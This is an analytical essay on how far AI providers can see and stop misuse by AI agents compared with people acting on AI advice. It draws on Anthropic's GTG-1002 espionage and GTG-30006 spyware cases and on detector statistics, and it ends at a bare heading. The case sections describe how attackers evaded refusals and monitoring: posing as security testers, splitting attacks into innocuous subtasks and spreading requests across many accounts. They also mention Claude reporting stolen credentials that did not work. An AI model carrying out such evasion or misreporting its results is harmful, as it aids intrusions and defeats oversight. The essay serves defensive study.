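# What AI providers can see and stop: harm done by AI agents compared with harm done by people on AI advice

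## The claim and what an AI provider can see

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and offers it to users over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with its Claude models. People use these models in two broad ways. In advisory use, the model supplies information, plans or drafts, and a person carries out the act. In agentic use, or execution, the model itself takes the steps by running commands, sending messages or operating software, while a person sets the goal and checks the work as often as they choose. A system that acts this way is an AI agent.

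The claim is that an AI provider can police an agent much more easily than a person acting on AI advice. For example, an agent might break into a company's server on its user's orders, one command after another, while a person might read an AI's instructions for making a weapon and follow them at home.

In its strongest version, the claim is that an agent's commands come from a model in the provider's data centre, so each one passes through the provider's systems before it takes effect anywhere else. That makes the provider a chokepoint, a step that every attempt must pass and where one party can watch and block. The provider can record the commands, filter them automatically and close the account. The attack then stalls, because the user was relying on the model to carry it out and may lack the skill to continue alone. Investigators can also use the record to see which account gave the orders.

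A provider is much less able to see and stop harm when a person acts on AI advice than when an AI agent acts. It sees the conversation, but most people who ask about poisons or network security have lawful reasons for asking. It cannot take back an answer the user has already read, and it learns what the user does next only if the user mentions it. The claim therefore combines two advantages, seeing harmful activity and being able to stop it, and a provider can have one without the other.

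### Who has argued it, and who doubts it

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, come closest to stating the claim, though they present it as a danger. They asked how governments, companies and the public could learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They say agents may be easier to monitor than humans because deployers, the companies that run AI systems and serve them to users, are a central intermediary. If agents take over much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents becomes information about their users, which a government or a deployer could abuse for surveillance. They therefore want more data to be collected only when the activity is riskier.

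Their paper examines three measures. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a bank, from which the bank can see that it is dealing with an agent and possibly which one. The mark can point to a fuller description of the agent, its user and its deployer. A regulator who receives complaints about a scam could use the mark on the transactions to find that description, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Real-time monitoring is an automated check on the agent's actions as they happen. It doesn't require stored records, but it finds only problems that software can detect immediately, so it suits clear rules such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on spending. Activity logs are stored records that investigators can use afterwards.

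The parties who could apply these measures see different things. The deployer generally has access to everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. A bank or a booking site sees only the requests that reach its own service, but it knows whether the money moved or the ticket was issued.

Chan and colleagues also list ways to get around the deployer. A malicious user may run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on his own hardware. He may also build an agent out of systems from several deployers, so that no single company handles enough of the work to find it suspicious. An agent with no human in the loop can also take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

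Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law on people who act on behalf of others and finds that visibility into AI agents remains limited, although developers have some ways to observe them. Developers can build agents that automatically keep detailed records of their actions, read the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and run experiments on an agent that nobody could run on a human employee. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision, researchers are only beginning to understand what happens inside the models, and people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies build and test their systems. The written reasoning may also misrepresent how the agent reached its decision. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent or punish them.

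Kolt worries mainly about agents that serve their users badly, but a criminal's agent may serve its user very well. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues, in an OpenAI paper on practices for governing agentic AI systems, suggested keeping ledgers of agents' actions and giving agents identifiers comparable to business registrations. Kolt quotes their argument that users who know more about what their agents do and how they reason will more easily notice that something has gone wrong and step in. This protection depends on the user wanting to step in. When the user is the attacker, only the provider, the victim and the third parties whose services the agent uses are left to notice the harm.

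### How an agent works through a provider

A language model produces text and nothing else. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, other software carries the request out, and the result flows back into the conversation. Such a request is a tool call, and a tool is any operation that the model may ask for, from a database query to a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, which has five steps:

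1. The user's application sends the provider a request. It contains the instruction, or prompt, and a list of the tools on offer, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take.
2. The model returns a tool call, which names one of the tools and fills in the inputs.
3. The application reads the inputs out of the call and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the provider a new request that adds the result of the operation to the conversation so far.
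5. The model returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or it returns a final answer and the cycle ends.

Suppose an intruder tells an agent to find a way into a firm's network. The model returns a command that lists the machines on the network, and the intruder's application runs it and sends back the list. The model then returns a command that examines one of those machines, and so on. After twenty rounds, the provider has the goal, twenty commands and twenty results, in order. It also has twenty chances to interfere, because its computers must produce each command before the application can run it. The claim is well supported in this case, since a chat about network security would give the provider nothing comparable.

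However, much depends on where step 3 takes place. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search, web page fetching and code execution. For these, it handles the request, the operation and the output, and a single user request can trigger several operations in a row. The customer's application runs all other tools. These include the tools that matter most to an intruder (the shell, file editing, and control of a desktop or browser) and all tools that customers define themselves, which account for the vast majority of tool traffic.

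OpenAI's products divide in the same way. OpenAI's *Using tools* separates tools that it hosts from software that runs shell commands, changes files or controls a computer, and advises developers to keep that software in their own systems. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* lists both a local and a hosted version of the shell, and refers developers to separate guidance on data retention for hosted tools.

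When the tool runs on the customer's side, the provider sees the command and the text that comes back, but not the effect. Anthropic notes that the model never receives the customer's code, only the customer's description of the tool and the result the customer returns. A tool named "update_record" may update a record in the customer's own database or in somebody else's. OpenAI lets the customer choose the format of the result, which may be structured data, an error code or plain text. Neither procedure requires the application to report truthfully. A careful attacker could remove the victim's name from every result before the provider receives it, though the model would then have less information to work with.

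The provider also cannot see activity that no longer needs the model. If an agent writes a program and the user runs it a thousand times, the provider sees the program being written but not the runs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an intruder who, working with Claude, placed a small add-on on victims' websites. The add-on ran on every page load, captured the passwords that visitors typed, encrypted them and stored them for collection. Such software keeps working after the provider closes the intruder's account, and only the website's owner can remove it.

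| | Advice only | Tool on the user's machine | Tool on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the step | A person | The user's application | The provider |
| What the provider receives | The questions, and whatever the user chooses to tell | The command and the text that the application sends back | The command, its execution and its output |
| What it does not see | The act | The real effect, and anything the application does without the model | What the user does with the output |
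| What closing the account stops | Further answers | Further commands, but no program already in place | Further commands, and code still running on those servers |

Real users move between these columns. Anthropic places its hacking cases on a range. At one end, people used Claude in conversation to help engineer malicious software. Further along, Claude ran commands against victims while a human made each targeting decision. At the far end, several agents worked in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. The company had described this pattern in November 2025 in the suspected state espionage campaign GTG-1002 (GTG numbers are its labels for groups caught misusing its models). It warns against reading the range as a scale of harm, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

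### Four conditions

For a provider to prevent a harm, four things have to be true:

1. The harmful step passes through the provider.
2. A readable record of it exists.
3. Someone, or some software, can recognise the harm in that record.
4. Someone acts on it before the harm is done.

The agent loop largely meets the requirement that the step pass through the provider, except for finished programs and results that the customer has doctored. Advice almost by definition does not meet it, because the person acts outside the provider's systems, though their preparations may still pass through the provider.

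Providers don't always keep a record of what passes through an agent's loop. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer can in principle see an agent's inputs because it runs the system, but may choose not to collect or store them to protect privacy. Some providers offer business customers zero data retention contracts, under which they don't keep the customer's prompts and answers. An automated filter can still read the text as it passes through, but the provider has no stored copy for an investigator to examine later.

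Criminal work is hard to recognize because it looks like lawful work. Firms hire testers to break into their own networks, and a tester's agent issues the same commands as a thief's. The difference is that the tester has permission, which is set out in a contract the provider has never seen. The provider must also act in time. A log that nobody reads until the victim complains meets the first three conditions, but by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

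The provider can stop an attempt only if all four conditions hold. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each condition held independently in nine cases out of ten, the provider would stop about 66 per cent of attempts (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656).

### Continued dependence

Whether a provider can act before the harm is done also depends heavily on how long, and for how many steps, the user still needs the provider's model to finish it. This may be called continued dependence. The following example is invented.

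Suppose an agent is set to attack one target a day for 30 days, and the provider notices and closes the account at the end of day 12. The agent has hit 12 targets, and closing the account spares the other 18. If the attacker returns with a new account after five days, the agent is idle from day 13 to day 17 and hits 13 more targets from day 18 to day 30. It then hits 25 targets in all, and closing the first account spares 5.

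In general, if an attack is planned to last T days, the provider stops it after day b, and the attacker returns g days later, the number of targets spared is g or T − b, whichever is smaller. The speed of the first ban makes no difference as long as the attacker returns before the 30 days are up, so a ban after day 3 also spares five targets. The provider can spare more targets by catching the attacker again or by making the return slower. If the provider needs 12 days to catch the attacker each time and the attacker needs 5 to return, the agent works 12 days out of every 17, or about 71 per cent of the time. If the attacker has no deadline, a ban only delays the attacks on the spared targets.

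If a person taking advice needs only a single answer and gets it on day 1, a ban on day 12 achieves nothing, because the provider cannot take back what the person has read. The claim holds in full in this case. But a person whose project needs 60 days of answers has had only a fifth of them by day 12. Those answers may be worth nothing if the remaining problems are the hard ones, or nearly everything if they are not. The person keeps what he has learned, so if he regains access five days after the ban, he finishes on day 65 instead of day 60.

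If the agent attacks all 30 targets in one night, however, a ban on day 12 protects none of them. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic describes one break-in that went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An AI that advises on a slow attack can therefore leave the provider more time to act than an agent that attacks quickly. The claim holds for agents only to the extent that they are slow or the provider's response is automatic.

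Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put a similar idea into a formal model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses less than a given level of risk. Theirs concerns an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They estimate the yearly harm by multiplying three things: the number of attempts, the damage from each success, and the chance of success averaged over the amounts of time that people are willing to invest. Safeguards enter the calculation as extra time. If a user makes Q requests a day and needs r of them, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost in getting round them, and the model sets

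p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and p_post is the chance with a protected one, each after the number of days in the brackets. The formula means that a user with the protected assistant reaches the same chance of success, but later.

The person with the 60-day project fits this model. He needs 600 requests at 10 a day, so a ban that delays him five days means he finishes on day 65 instead of day 60. The ban reduces harm only to the extent that some people would spend 60 days on such a project but not 65. A provider that wants bans to matter therefore has to make them hard to recover from, which is why the assistant in the safety case also has identity checks on new accounts.

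Clymer and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much time an attacker loses to a ban. Red-teamers, people the developer pays to get past its safeguards, keep their accounts during the main test. The developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines the size of the penalty. The experiment does not measure how long the developer takes to notice that an account should be banned.

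For the developer's response, the paper instead assumes that once an evaluation predicts risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month, a figure it calls arbitrary. In one simulation, the safeguards collapse all at once and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. That margin depends on the simulation's example parameters. The paper acknowledges that a month is too slow if a method of defeating the safeguards lets a user do large-scale harm within a few days, and that the safety argument is hard to make wherever a small number of requests is enough to cause harm. It leaves fast harms as an open question. These limits apply to harm from a single dangerous answer, and by the same reasoning they would apply to an agent that finishes a harmful task overnight.

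### Where to step in between a capability and a harm

The dispute about agents is part of an older debate over the best point to interrupt misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities for misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Interventions can limit capabilities, for instance by filtering a model's answers; reduce the harm as it spreads; or punish the misuse and learn from it afterwards.

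They think limits on capabilities are often a blunt tool because they apply far from the harm itself. Measures closer to the harm can take account of more facts, such as what the user made with the model and then did with it. They give the example of someone asking how best to hack a particular network, who could be a criminal or a security professional looking for weak points. Whether the answer is harmless depends on context that the model's maker often lacks.

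In these terms, the claim about agents is that a provider moves down the chain when its model carries out the actions. A company whose model answers questions supplies a capability, while a company whose model issues the commands is present at the misuse itself and receives some of the missing context, including the address of the machine under attack, the contents of the files that come back, and the order of the steps. This would improve what Anderljung and Hazell call the Targetedness Ratio, a measure of how much a restriction affects misuse compared with legitimate use.

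Suppose, for illustration, that ten thousand people use a model for network security and ten of them mean harm. A filter on their questions flags nine of the ten along with 5 per cent of everyone else, so reviewers must find nine criminals among about 500 innocent customers. If a filter on an agent's commands and results also flags nine of the ten but only one in a thousand honest customers, reviewers see nine criminals and about ten innocent people, few enough to investigate them all. Whether real commands separate the two groups this well is an empirical question, and the hired security tester is an obvious case where they may not.

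Two further points in the paper weaken the case for a sharp line between agents and advice. First, it suggests that a provider can make its filters more precise by looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs. This works for conversations as well as commands, so a provider whose model advises on a 60-day project can judge the questions together. Second, the provider is seldom the only party that can step in. To stop people from making toxins with the help of AI, Anderljung and Hazell want models behind an interface that logs outputs and who requested them. But they expect controls outside AI to matter even more, such as chemical synthesis companies screening their orders. A person who acts on advice has to buy materials, and the seller can see the purchase.

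### Where the provider's view ends

Influence operations are efforts to steer public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic says a social media site usually notices such an operation once its content is circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while the actors are still building it. The actors use its model to plan the campaign, choose targets and write material, which leaves signals that its systems can detect. The company says it loses visibility once the operation is live, so its investigators use open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting to find out what happened afterwards.

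Much of this work is drafting, which is close to advisory use, but the provider sees it before the harm happens. When the preparation is long and consists of text, a provider can have early warning without seeing the act itself.

Two of the nine operations in the report had very different outcomes. A French advertising agency ran one of them, using Claude to write and rewrite articles for some 70 fake news websites and spread them through about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and writes that it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. The ban may be only part of the reason the audience was so small, since the company also notes that influence operations often fail to reach real people.

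The second operation supplied daily material to Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The man behind the account told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the news and to remove signs that a machine had written the text. When he asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and he attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The material went out on FM radio and reached the national broadcaster. Anthropic investigated the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which had been following the station from outside, and then closed it. This ended the drafting on Claude, but the station stayed on the air.

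## Two hacking operations: one run by Claude, one built with it

Hacking is a good test of the claim because some attackers let an AI model carry out the break-in, while others have it write software that they later use without its help. Anthropic has published a detailed account of one case of each kind, and in both the attackers hid their purpose by splitting the work into small tasks.

### An espionage campaign that Claude ran

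Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

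The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run programs. This software, which Anthropic calls a framework, divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude at once and kept track of the results across sessions. Claude could also operate other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Most were free programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. They ran on the group's own machines, so Anthropic received only the commands and the results.

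A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote a report. A person read the report and decided whether Claude should break in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, and a person decided whether it could use them to go further into the network. Claude then searched the victim's databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and a person chose what to take. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

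Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but has not published the calculation. In one example in its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time in these examples is roughly 3 to 5 per cent, less than the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic's estimate implies, so the company may be counting human work that the examples leave out.

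Some of that work came before the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without the framework.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

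### Two weeks to recognise the attack

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators had to disguise theirs. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The framework also gave each copy of Claude one small job, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password works, without the overall plan.

Anthropic therefore had most of the attack in its records, but split across requests that each looked like routine technical work on their own. To recognise the attack, it had to connect requests from many sessions and several accounts, and then doubt the cover story. The company says the role-play hid the group long enough for it to launch the campaign, and that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

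Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, testified to Congress in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the company runs several detection systems, including classifiers for hacking and YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to identify known kinds of malicious material. One of these systems prompted an immediate human investigation, but Graham did not say which one.

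The logs also held signs that no person at a keyboard could have produced. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which fits a model analysing stolen files better than one explaining things to a reader. Anthropic cites both facts as evidence that the model was working on its own, though it does not say that the request rate led it to detect the campaign. A person who asks a chatbot for advice leaves no such trace, so an agent is easier to spot in this respect. But many honest customers run agents just as fast, and a provider that investigated every fast account would spend most of its time on them.

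Anthropic first described the rate as thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day after publication. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, repeated the uncorrected rate in its commentary on the hearing. SANS's main point, which does not depend on the rate, is that two weeks is a fast response to an attack this hard to detect, but still gave an automated system that long to work on 30 targets.

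Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Up to 24 days may therefore have passed between the first confirmed attack and the last ban, and some accounts may have kept working during the investigation.

The records were very useful once somebody was reading them. Claude had documented each stage of the attacks for its operators, including the systems it had mapped and the credentials it had stolen. This produced so much material that Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse it. The request times also helped with attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop's reporter described these details as circumstantial, and Klein said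 he could not disclose all of the evidence that pointed to China.

### Spying software that Claude helped to write

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case it labels GTG-30006. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build software for spying on people inside Iran. The accounts were spread over 16 organisations with one user each, where an organisation is only a unit of account registration on Claude. Anthropic does not say whether the operator worked for the Iranian state.

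The software included phishing pages, which copied the login screens of familiar products to collect passwords. Other pages delivered the spying program. They posed as tools for getting around censorship or as a Persian-language news brand the operator had invented. The operator designed them to show harmful content only to visitors with an Iranian internet address, so a researcher who opened one from another country would probably have found nothing wrong.

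Once on a Windows computer, the spying program could take screenshots, steal saved passwords and record keystrokes while the victim was using the messaging app Telegram. A related Android app uploaded a phone's contacts, messages and media. The operator also used Claude to design scripts that would take login tokens from a victim's computer and use them to copy the victim's mailbox. The scripts imitated Microsoft's Outlook program, and Anthropic considers their traffic indistinguishable from Outlook's.

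Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the operator split the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The reason is much the same as in the espionage campaign. Thousands of honest developers also ask for login pages, and a request for one doesn't show whose passwords the page will collect.

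Even on open requests, a nine-in-ten refusal rate protects less than it seems to if the user can ask again. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of at least one answer is then about 52 per cent after seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52) and about 90 per cent after 22. But a provider that counts refusals can treat a run of them as a warning and close the account long before the 22nd attempt. Spreading the work over 16 accounts makes the pattern harder to detect, because each account collects only a few refusals.

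Anthropic writes that the operator used Claude throughout to build and test the tools, not to conduct live operations. Anthropic therefore would not have seen a victim open a fake page or lose control of a mailbox. It does not say when the operation began, when it was detected, or how many victims there were.

### The two cases under the four conditions

The table sets the cases against the four conditions and adds the effect of the bans.

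| | GTG-1002, espionage | GTG-30006, spying software |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step passes through Anthropic | Yes, for the steps Claude carried out | No, only the writing and testing |
| Readable record | Commands, results, Claude's notes on each attack | Requests, code, tests |
| Recognition | Up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack | Immediate for most open requests, weaker for divided work |
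| Action before the harm | Too late for a handful of targets | Unknown |
| What the bans stopped | Further commands from Claude | Further writing and testing |
| What the bans left in place | Stolen data, hidden accounts, access passed to other teams | Every finished program |

The espionage campaign meets the first two conditions, on which the claim about agents relies most. The third condition delayed everything else. Graham testified that most of the intrusion attempts failed, but neither he nor Anthropic's report attributes this to the bans, and some may have failed because the targets had good defences or because Claude made mistakes. The bans may have saved anywhere from no organisations to more than 20.

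Some of the harm also outlasted the bans, since only the victims can close the ways into their systems. In Anthropic's example of an attack on a database, Claude created a hidden user account so that the intruders could return. The company also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions.

Because Claude had issued the commands itself, Anthropic could work out from its record which organisations had been attacked and notify them. By contrast, the Iranian operator's record contained tools for use against people who had not yet become victims, or whose names never reached Claude. Anthropic mentions one named Windows user, whose browser data somebody in the same cluster of activity meant to destroy. It had almost nobody else to warn, and it passed its findings to public and private partners.

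However, Anthropic had a chance to stop the Iranian operator earlier, because it saw the software while the operator was still building it. Each refusal withheld a part before anyone could use it. In the espionage campaign, Claude could scan a network, write the code for a break-in and be ready to use it within hours, so a filter had to block the right command before Claude ran it.

The bans probably delayed both attackers, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much. An attacker who has already registered 16 free accounts can register more. The espionage group kept its framework and free tools, and could in principle connect them to a new account or another company's model. Anthropic tried to make this harder by sharing technical traces of the campaign with partners, including other leading AI companies.

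Others could also see parts of each operation. The espionage group's tools were well known, so the targets' security staff had a fair chance of noticing them. The Iranian software sent stolen data through Telegram and commercial cloud storage, whose operators could close the receiving accounts. Those companies, unlike Anthropic, could interrupt the spying after Claude's part in it was over.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

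These two cases cannot show which pattern is more common. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and compared the summaries with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. This gave them 13,873 observations of techniques, from early scouting to the final damage.

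| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or doing the final damage | 22.5% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |
| Using remote login services | Under 1.5% (fewer than 12 accounts) |

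Most of the attackers Anthropic caught were therefore more like the Iranian operator than like the espionage group. They used Claude to prepare, and comparatively few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Some of the middle rows are ambiguous, since an account could be counted under data collection either because Claude collected the data or because it wrote a program to collect it.

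The study also shows that an attacker can use an agent without the attack passing through the provider. Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, which is an agent, but only about one in 15 used Claude to move through a victim's network. Most had an agent writing tools on their own computers. The researchers' risk scores did not differ significantly between attackers who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only the coding agent.

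Those scores run from 0 to 100 and add together the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. A high score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict success. The 54 accounts that moved through networks averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. GTG-1002 scored 100, although several low-risk attackers used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because Claude chained the techniques together and chose the next step itself. A detector that looks for suspicious techniques one by one would be unlikely to rank that campaign above dozens of others.

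The attackers moved closer to live operations during the year. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to about 56 per cent in the second. Tool building fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent, while searching for accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated removal of data by 6.2 per cent. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of the rise in scores. If the trend is real, more of the harm will pass through providers' systems, which would strengthen the claim about agents.

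Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of the hacking operations it described. This is consistent with the trend but adds little evidence for it, because the company chose those cases as the most notable and novel.

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence staff. The study does not report how many each method found, or how long the accounts had been active before the ban. It includes only banned accounts whose activity the researchers could describe in enough detail. Attackers who divided their work well enough to go unnoticed are missing from the numbers and may use Claude quite differently.

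In response, Anthropic is developing signals for patterns the ATT&CK catalogue does not cover, such as long chains of automatic steps and changes of direction that the AI chooses. On its most capable models, it now runs filters that block individual requests for prohibited activity, including ransomware development and mass removal of data, without needing a human investigation first. The company also has a verification programme for security professionals, because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests.

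### How many alarms are false

Because of those shared requests, false alarms are the main drawback of monitoring agents. Snowflake, which sells data storage and AI services to businesses, has published figures from a detector for dangerous agent activity. The detector reads a whole session in order, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the results. Snowflake ran it on a fixed set of its own internal data, and reviewers then checked 610 sessions it had flagged.

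They confirmed 21 of these as dangerous, or 3.4 per cent. They classed two more as possible detections, and 26 needed more context. The other 561, or 92 per cent, were authorised engineering and security work, such as checking permissions, fixing a technical environment or reviewing defences. The reviewers therefore read about 27 legitimate sessions for each confirmed case. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were dangerous, the share would be only 8 per cent.

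Snowflake warns against treating these numbers as the detector's accuracy in normal use. The detector chose which sessions were reviewed, so the review cannot show how many dangerous ones the detector missed. The reviewers also applied a conservative standard. The 21 confirmed cases include some where a person directed the agent to do something unauthorised and others where the agent went beyond what the person had asked. A company's own staff probably include few criminals, which makes false alarms more common than they would be among accounts that a provider already suspects.

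An AI provider would find it harder to check whether its outside customers had permission for what they were doing. Snowflake's reviewers could check this because the company employed the person and owned the systems. Anthropic had no such way to check the espionage group's cover story. Reading the full sequence of an agent's actions did help Snowflake's reviewers see who had started a task and what effect it had, which a list of chat questions would seldom reveal. This is an advantage of agentic use, but only if someone reads the sessions.

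### Can anyone check the providers' accounts?

Nearly everything publicly known about what Claude did in these operations comes from Anthropic. Security researchers objected to this as soon as the company published its account of GTG-1002 in November 2025.

Their main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as web addresses and digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. CyberScoop quoted the British researcher Kevin Beaumont: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." A security specialist who writes as djnn made the same point in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, adding that readers could verify little of the information. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details for *Anthropic claims of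 Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Klein told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He also had a stake, since Meta released open-weight models. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and does not show that any particular statement is false.

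Other critics accepted that the campaign had happened but doubted how much of it Claude had done. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, a specialist in security breaches, asked why attackers should get such good work out of models that frustrate everyone else. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa described the operation as a hybrid in which people directed the AI, and thought existing scripts could be about as efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, thought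 the account was probably overstated but found several details convincing, including the division of tasks, the false findings and the low success rate.

Anthropic's admissions make its account somewhat more credible, although the company chose which failures to disclose. A company that only wanted to advertise its model had no need to report that Claude invented passwords, that most of the attacks failed, or that the safeguards did worse when the work was divided.

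In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, analysts at the research firm Forrester defended such disclosures, comparing them to the warnings about attacks that companies in other industries already share and arguing that they give security managers information to act on. This argument supports publishing the accounts but doesn't show whether a given one is accurate.

Official documents can make the account look better confirmed than it is. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its summary of the campaign from Anthropic's report when it wrote to request the company's testimony. Graham then testified under oath, which makes a false statement riskier, but he was the company's own witness. The catalogue entry for the campaign, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites the same single source for every technique it lists. MITRE's staff classified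 what Anthropic had described and reported no evidence of their own from a victim's network.

Security firms have sometimes found AI use from the outside. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report, which had no indicators, with an October 2025 report from the security firm Volexity, which did. Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models, because the group worked at a high tempo, ran a wide variety of campaigns and made nonsensical decisions, though it said no single piece of evidence was conclusive. An investigator on the victim's side can publish traces for others to check but has to infer that a model was involved. The provider knows what its model did, but outsiders cannot read the customer logs that prove it.

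Anthropic answered part of the criticism in its September 2026 report, which lists indicators for several cases, including GTG-30006. The report also overlaps with outside work in one case, a Russian espionage operation that stole data from hotel guests. Anthropic points out that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described the same method of theft in July 2026. Microsoft's report is evidence that the attacks happened, but Anthropic is still the source for Claude's part in them.

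Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted a user of X who still accused Anthropic of making more claims that nobody could verify and the press of repeating them. One anonymous post is weak evidence of what experts thought, but it is partly right. The indicators for GTG-30006 can help others find the spying software, but they cannot be used to confirm that Claude refused nine requests in ten. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 80 to 90 per cent figure for GTG-1002, the number of successful break-ins or the two-week detection time. An independent investigator would need access to the logs to check these figures and to the victims' systems to check the intrusions.

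Two of the open questions affect how far GTG-1002 supports the claim that agents are easier to police. If Mitrokotsa is right that ordinary scripts could have done much of the work, the group needed Claude less than Anthropic suggests, and losing the accounts set it back less. The other question is whether the group was trying to hide. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to its own models had little reason to use a closely watched American one, and she suspected that it wanted the publicity. If so, the campaign shows what a provider can see when the attacker does not mind being seen, and a more careful group would have kept its agent off Anthropic's servers.

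## Attacks through stolen keys and unretained logs

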